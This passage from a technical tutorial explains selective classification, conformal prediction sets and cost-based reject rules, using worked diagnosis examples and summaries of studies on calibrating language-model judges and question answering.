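Under the worst-case rule, a doctor chooses the broad drug, which raises the guaranteed minimum pay-off by 10 points but lowers the average by 29.5. The choice would be the same if the narrow drug had a pay-off of 59 against bacterium 2, even though the minimum would then rise by only one point. A doctor who treats many such patients and can tolerate a pay-off of 50 would find the rule over-cautious.

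The rule behaves this way because it gives a class with a probability of 0.15 the same weight as one with 0.80. If the doctor knew only that the cause was bacterium 1 or 2, the narrow drug would be better on average whenever bacterium 1 had more than a 20% chance. The set does not include that probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that a prediction set alone does not determine the best decision.

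makes the general point that a prediction set alone does not determine the best decision.

The doctor's choice also changes with the target. At 90%, the set contains only bacterium 1, so the doctor following the rule picks the narrow drug, with a promised pay-off of 100. One in five patients in group B do not get that pay-off, although the guarantee still holds over all patients.

Sets designed for the decision can make better use of the permitted misses. Once the doctor has settled on the broad drug, which has a utility of 60 against all three bacteria, the set may as well contain all three. Including the extra label doesn't lower the guaranteed minimum, and it saves some misses for patients whose guaranteed minimum would rise if a class were left out. Kiyani and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works with estimated probabilities and keeps the set coverage guarantee. In their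 experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it achieved higher utility than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

The worst-case rule can also be too risky, because it excludes classes outside the set, however harmful they are. For the skin mark described earlier, a 95% target gives a set with mole and age spot. Neither needs treatment, so sending the patient home looks safe, but the calculation leaves out the 5% chance of melanoma. An expected pay-off would include that chance, weighted by how bad a missed melanoma is.

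For the skin mark, a set with two labels can settle the decision because both labels call for the same action. If the user acts without review only in such cases, set coverage limits her joint error to α, but it doesn't limit her selective risk, the share of wrong decisions among those she takes. The same is true of one-label sets. A selective classifier can also use the shared action, by treating mole and age spot as one class, "harmless", with a probability of 0.95. A fixed-order test on that class then limits her selective risk.

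## When one answer is used without review

Many systems can use only one answer, so a set of several candidates doesn't help them. A voice assistant that serves a stored response performs one action, a labelling program writes one label into a dataset, and a chatbot gives one answer. A language model that compares two texts has to name the better one. All of these systems need a selective classifier. Their designers must decide which error to limit, how strictly to limit it, and what to do with the inputs the classifier declines to answer.

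### Joint error or selective risk

A user who has just received an answer needs to know the selective risk. An operator responsible for every wrong action can use the joint error to estimate how many to expect. At 10,000 requests a day, a joint error of 1% means about 100 wrong actions a day, whatever the acceptance rate.

However, joint error depends partly on requests that the system never answers. Suppose 1,000 requests in an unsupported language are added to the 1,000-case example, and the system refers them all. At a threshold of 0.80, joint error halves from 6.2% to 3.1%, but selective risk stays at 7.3% and the answers are no more reliable. An operator who tracks joint error from month to month should therefore check that the mix of requests has not changed.

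In automatic labelling, the right measure depends on what happens to the referrals. Suppose a program labels the 850 cases in groups A and B and gets 62 wrong. If people correctly label the other 150 and all 1,000 go into the dataset, 6.2% of its labels are wrong, which is the joint error. If the developer discards the 150 instead, 7.3% of the remaining labels are wrong, which is the selective risk. Discarding them also removes all of group C, so a model trained on the dataset gets no examples of the hardest cases.

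### Chow's rule

A limit on either error still needs a value for α. Chow's rule starts from costs instead. Let p(x) be the probability that the top class is wrong for input x, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Releasing the answer then costs p(x) × (cost of an error) on average, and referring it costs one review. The decision on one input does not affect the cost of any other, so the total is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option every time:

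release when p(x) < cost of a review ÷ cost of an error.

If one error is as bad as 10 reviews, the system should release an answer without review when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. In the 1,000-case example, that chance is 2% in group A, 20% in group B and 50% in group C, so the system should release only the answers in group A.

| Policy | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
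|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 12 | 120 | 400 | 520 |
| Release A and B | 62 | 620 | 150 | 770 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release everything | 137 | 1,370 | 0 | 1,370 |

The best policy depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. If an error costs less than two reviews, releasing everything is cheapest. If it costs between two and five reviews, the system should release groups A and B, and if it costs between five and 50, only group A. Above 50, people should review every case.

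If a reviewer is wrong with probability h(x), the expected cost of referral is the cost of the review plus h(x) times the cost of an error. This makes release more attractive and raises the cut-off by h(x). With the costs above, the system should release group B if reviewers get more than 10% of those cases wrong.

The loss can differ between mistakes. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, a 2025 paper, states the general rule, which is to refer a case when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss assigned to a referral. Take the skin mark with probabilities of 0.80 for a mole, 0.15 for an age spot and 0.05 for melanoma. Suppose that a review has a loss of 1, calling an age spot a mole also has a loss of 1, and calling a melanoma a mole has a loss of 100. Answering "mole" has an expected loss of 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.15, which is more than the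 loss of 1 for a review, so the case should go to a doctor.

The cut-off can vary widely within one system, such as a voice assistant. Basu puts the price of passing a request to a large language model at one to five cents. At two cents, the cut-off is 10% for a wrong weather report that causes the user 20 cents' worth of annoyance, and 0.01% for a wrong payment that costs $200. Certifying a selective risk that low with 90% confidence would take about 23,000 accepted examples without a mistake, so the cache should probably not handle payments.

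### The cost ratio is not the right α

Chow's rule applies the 10% cost ratio as a cut-off to each answer, whereas selective risk is an average over all released answers. Using 10% as the limit on selective risk would therefore be a mistake, because very safe answers can offset ones that are riskier than the cut-off allows.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, worked out what the best system does under three different goals:

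- minimise the total cost of errors and referrals;
- answer as many inputs as possible within a limit on selective risk;
- minimise selective risk while answering at least a given share of inputs.

If the true probabilities are known, the solution is to release an answer when its chance of error is below a cut-off. The system may have to decide at random when the chance equals the cut-off. Only the cut-off depends on the goal. Under a limit on selective risk, the cut-off is at or above that limit.

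In the 1,000-case example, a system that answers as many cases as it can within a 10% selective risk answers all of groups A and B and a random 38% of group C. On average, it answers 907.5 cases and makes 90.75 mistakes. Half of its answers in group C are wrong. With a loss of 10 per mistake and 1 per review, its total loss is 907.5 + 92.5 = 1,000, the same as reviewing every case.

The match is not a coincidence. Compared with a review, each released answer saves

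cost of a review − selective risk × cost of an error,

which is zero when selective risk equals the cost ratio. To save money, the user needs a selective risk well below that ratio. Chow's rule gives 2% in the example.

The rule also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues showed the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. For example, if one error counted as much as ten reviews, the rule would send for review nearly every request that the MASSIVE classifier handled, because the classifier's scores were far too low.

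However, the system doesn't need exact probabilities, because it only has to determine which side of the cut-off an input is on. With a cut-off of 20%, it makes no difference whether the top class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the scores rank inputs well, a user can find the threshold with the lowest total cost on one labelled sample, then bound its selective risk on another. For group A, a fresh sample with 12 mistakes in 600 accepted cases puts selective risk below about 3.0% with 90% confidence. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the total cost is then at most about 580.

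### Giving reviewers a prediction set

Prediction sets could make the remaining reviews cheaper. Suppose the system releases its answers for group A without review and gives reviewers 95% prediction sets for the other 400 cases, with two labels per set in group B and three in group C. Suppose also that choosing from a set costs half as much as an ordinary review, that reviewers must choose a label from the set, and that they always choose the true class when the set contains it.

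The reviews now cost 200 instead of 400, but the sets lack the true class in 27.5 cases, and these mistakes add 275. With the 120 for mistakes in group A, the total is 595, compared with 520 for ordinary reviews.

The whole loss comes from group C. In group B, the sets save 125 on reviews and cause 12.5 mistakes, which also cost 125. In group C, they save 75 and cause mistakes that cost 150. As in Chow's reasoning, restricting a reviewer to a set lowers the total cost only if the chance that the set lacks the true class is below the saving per review divided by the cost of an error, which here is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%.

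Any one of these changes would make the sets cheaper overall:

- An error costs less than about 7.3 reviews.
- Choosing from a set costs less than about 0.31 of an ordinary review.
- Without sets, reviewers make at least eight mistakes in the 400 cases. With sets, they still make none when the true class is there.
- Reviewers may answer "none of these", which triggers an ordinary review, and they notice at least nine of the 27.5 cases in which the true class is missing. If they noticed all of them, the total would fall to 347.5.

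The last change is the easiest because it only requires an extra button. The assumption that prediction sets halve the effort of a review is harder to defend. In the randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, sets did not reliably save time, and people often chose the wrong label from a set that contained the right one.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, because people cannot read millions of answers. The judge usually picks the better of two answers, and its choice serves as an automatic label. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) bounds the selective risk of such a judge, where an error is a choice that differs from that of the majority of human annotators.

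The system is a cascade in which Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if needed, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The thresholds come from a fixed-order test on 500 human-labeled pairs, at a 90% confidence level.

The models' own probabilities overestimated how often people would agree with their verdicts. Jung and colleagues therefore show the judge a few example preferences from one annotator, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning verdict, so disagreement among the simulated annotators lowers it. For GPT-4 on a benchmark of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to 10.

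The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement. Each method ran on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no threshold | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-order test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

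The third method fails about half the time because it leaves no margin for sampling error. The cascade's acceptance rate for pairs was only two percentage points lower, and it met the target almost twice as often, although part of the difference may come from the extra models.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs and met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts, but with five simulated annotators the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 verdict on every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than that and still accepted 60.9%.

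The average agreement on Chatbot Arena was 85.8%, barely above the target, which is hard to reconcile with the method. With about 316 accepted calibration pairs, a binomial test at 90% confidence passes only if at most 38 verdicts, or 12%, differ from people's. Average agreement should then be closer to 88%. If the system used a looser test, a strict one would accept fewer pairs.

The accepted pairs were also easier for people to judge. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs, compared with 81.5% on refused ones. This suggests that the confidence score detects real ambiguity. It also means that a ranking of chatbots based only on accepted pairs would leave out the close comparisons.

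A developer usually calibrates the judge on answers from existing models and then uses it on answers from new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on pairs from one set of models and testing on pairs from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though it accepted a slightly smaller share of pairs. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger judges would probably accept more pairs, but they would need their own calibration.

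### Language models answering questions

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) limits joint error, which it calls the "confident-error rate". A language model solves each problem 16 times, and a separate model scores each solution. A weighted vote then selects the final answer, with higher-scoring solutions counting more. The winning answer's share of the vote is the confidence score. Conformal risk control uses 200 labelled problems to set the threshold for this confidence score.

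The table shows averages over 20 splits of the data for three small open models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MATH-Hard is the most difficult level of MATH. Selective risk is 1 minus the reported accuracy of the released answers.

| Problems and model | Limit on joint error | Joint error | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
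| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 10% | 9.4% | 95% | 9.9% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5% | 4.2% | 80% | 5.1% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 9.8% | 75% | 12.8% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 5% | 4.9% | 63% | 7.7% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9.4% | 55% | 16.8% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 5% | 4.6% | 45% | 9.8% |

On easy problems, the two error rates are nearly the same because the system answers almost everything. On MATH-Hard, one in six of the answers a student received under the 10% limit would be wrong. To bring that below one in ten, the developer had to halve the limit, which reduced the acceptance rate from 55% to 45%.

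With only 200 calibration problems and a 10% limit, the joint error typically varies by about two percentage points in either direction from one calibration set to another.

Gu and colleagues prove that a threshold raises accuracy exactly when right answers pass it more often than wrong ones. In the 1,000-case example, 91% of right answers pass a threshold of 0.80, compared with 45% of wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the two rates were close, so withholding answers improved accuracy only slightly.

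On GSM8K, the released answers were 90.1% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a simple majority vote on all problems. Most of that gain came from the weighted vote, which reached 87.4% with no answers withheld. On MATH-Hard, the weighted vote was no more accurate than the simple one, and nearly all of the gain came from withholding answers.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) limits selective risk instead. Wang, Duan and colleagues argue that prediction sets for question answering usually contain wrong candidates, which makes them a poor fit for tasks that need one definitive answer. Their method is close to the fixed-order test described earlier, with an exact binomial bound and 95% confidence. It bounds what the paper calls the "false discovery rate", which here means the error rate among accepted answers, not an average over batches.

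The paper tests five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers under a 15% limit, while an earlier method based on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept 49%.

The acceptance rate can be calculated from other figures in the paper. The model was wrong on about 16.5% of all questions and on 14.2% of those it answered under the limit. If it kept 85% of its correct answers, it must have answered about 83% of the questions. It therefore withheld about one answer in six to lower the error rate by just over two percentage points, and most of the withheld answers were right.

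Wang and colleagues also report that in some tests, a version with Hoeffding's looser bound kept more correct answers than the version with the exact bound, by 13 percentage points in one case. A looser bound cannot accept more answers from the same data, so the difference probably comes from the scoring. A method scores zero for any trial in which its error rate on the test questions exceeds the limit, and the looser bound makes the method more cautious, so it has fewer such trials.

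These guarantees all depend on how the developer decides whether an answer is correct. COIN counts a free-text answer as correct if an automatic similarity score against the reference is high enough. Gu and colleagues found that grading errors limited how low the measured error on MATH could go. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the system can meet its error limit while users receive more mistakes than promised.

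### Confident mistakes

A threshold cannot remove mistakes that have the same score as the best answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with semantic entropy, a common confidence measure. The system asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it all ten times, which also gives an entropy of zero.

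One study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and biomedical questions. For Qwen3-4B, many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy near zero. Suppose that 40% of answers have zero entropy and 15% of those are wrong. The system has to accept or refuse all the zero-entropy answers together, so no threshold can bring selective risk down to 10%.

Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a second signal, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. They trained the classifier on questions with known answers. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a wrong answer had a higher risk score than a right one 84% of the time with entropy alone and 91% with both signals.

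The study targets selective risk but offers no guarantee. It uses the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting the target on the calibration questions, the same approach that failed half the time for Jung and colleagues. It reports acceptance rates only as curves. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, the curves show that entropy could not bring selective risk below 15% unless the model answered almost no questions.

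To measure reliability, Phillips and colleagues averaged the gap between target and actual selective risk over targets from 5% to 30%. For Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, the second signal reduced this gap from 21.5 percentage points to 5.7. For Qwen3-4B, the gap rose from 4.5 to 7.7, although the ranking improved. Each threshold came from only about 150 questions, so sampling error alone would produce gaps of roughly four or five points. Gemma's 21.5-point gap is much larger than that, which makes it better evidence of a faulty score.

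With a fixed-order test, confident mistakes would cost the user answers, because fewer thresholds would pass, but they would not break the guarantee.

A developer can look for this problem before calibration. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never reduces accuracy on the cases above it if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the scores above that band. This is because the accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy in the band and the accuracy above it, so removing a band that is no more accurate than the rest cannot lower the average. To check the condition, the developer sorts held-out cases by score and compares each band's accuracy with the accuracy of the cases above it.

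In Doku's experiments, scores based on the amount of available data worked well when the main problem was a lack of data, as with new users of a film recommender. When tastes had changed over time, these scores broke the condition as often as random scores did, because a long history can be out of date.

### Choosing a method

A developer can work through the following questions in order.

1. Who receives the output? If a person can choose among candidates, or the system can ask a question that separates them, a prediction set may be more useful than a single answer. If a program acts on the output, or a reader will take it as the answer, the system needs a selective classifier. One-label sets can fill this role only after a test on fresh labels has bounded their error rate.

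2. Which error matters? For someone who acts on a released answer, it is selective risk, and α should be well below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. An operator who limits joint error instead should publish the acceptance rate with it so that users can work out the selective risk. If cases arrive in large batches, a limit on the false coverage rate is another option.

3. How many labelled cases exist? They have to resemble future cases, and only the accepted ones count towards a test of selective risk. A developer with 200 labelled cases who expects to accept half of them will have about 100. With 90% confidence, these can certify a 10% limit if they contain at most five mistakes and a 5% limit if they contain at most one. They cannot certify a 1% limit. If the sample is too small, people can review every case at first, which also produces the missing labels.

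4. What happens to referrals? The rules above assume that someone can take them all. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes the alternative, a cap on the referral rate, for cases where review capacity is the bottleneck. If reviewers can handle 100 of the 1,000 cases, the system has to release groups A and B and 50 cases from group C. It then makes 87 mistakes in 900 answers, a selective risk of 9.7%. If they can handle only 50, selective risk is at least 11.8%, and a 10% limit is out of reach without more reviewers or a better classifier. Random audits of released answers use some of the same capacity, so the developer should set it aside before choosing the threshold.
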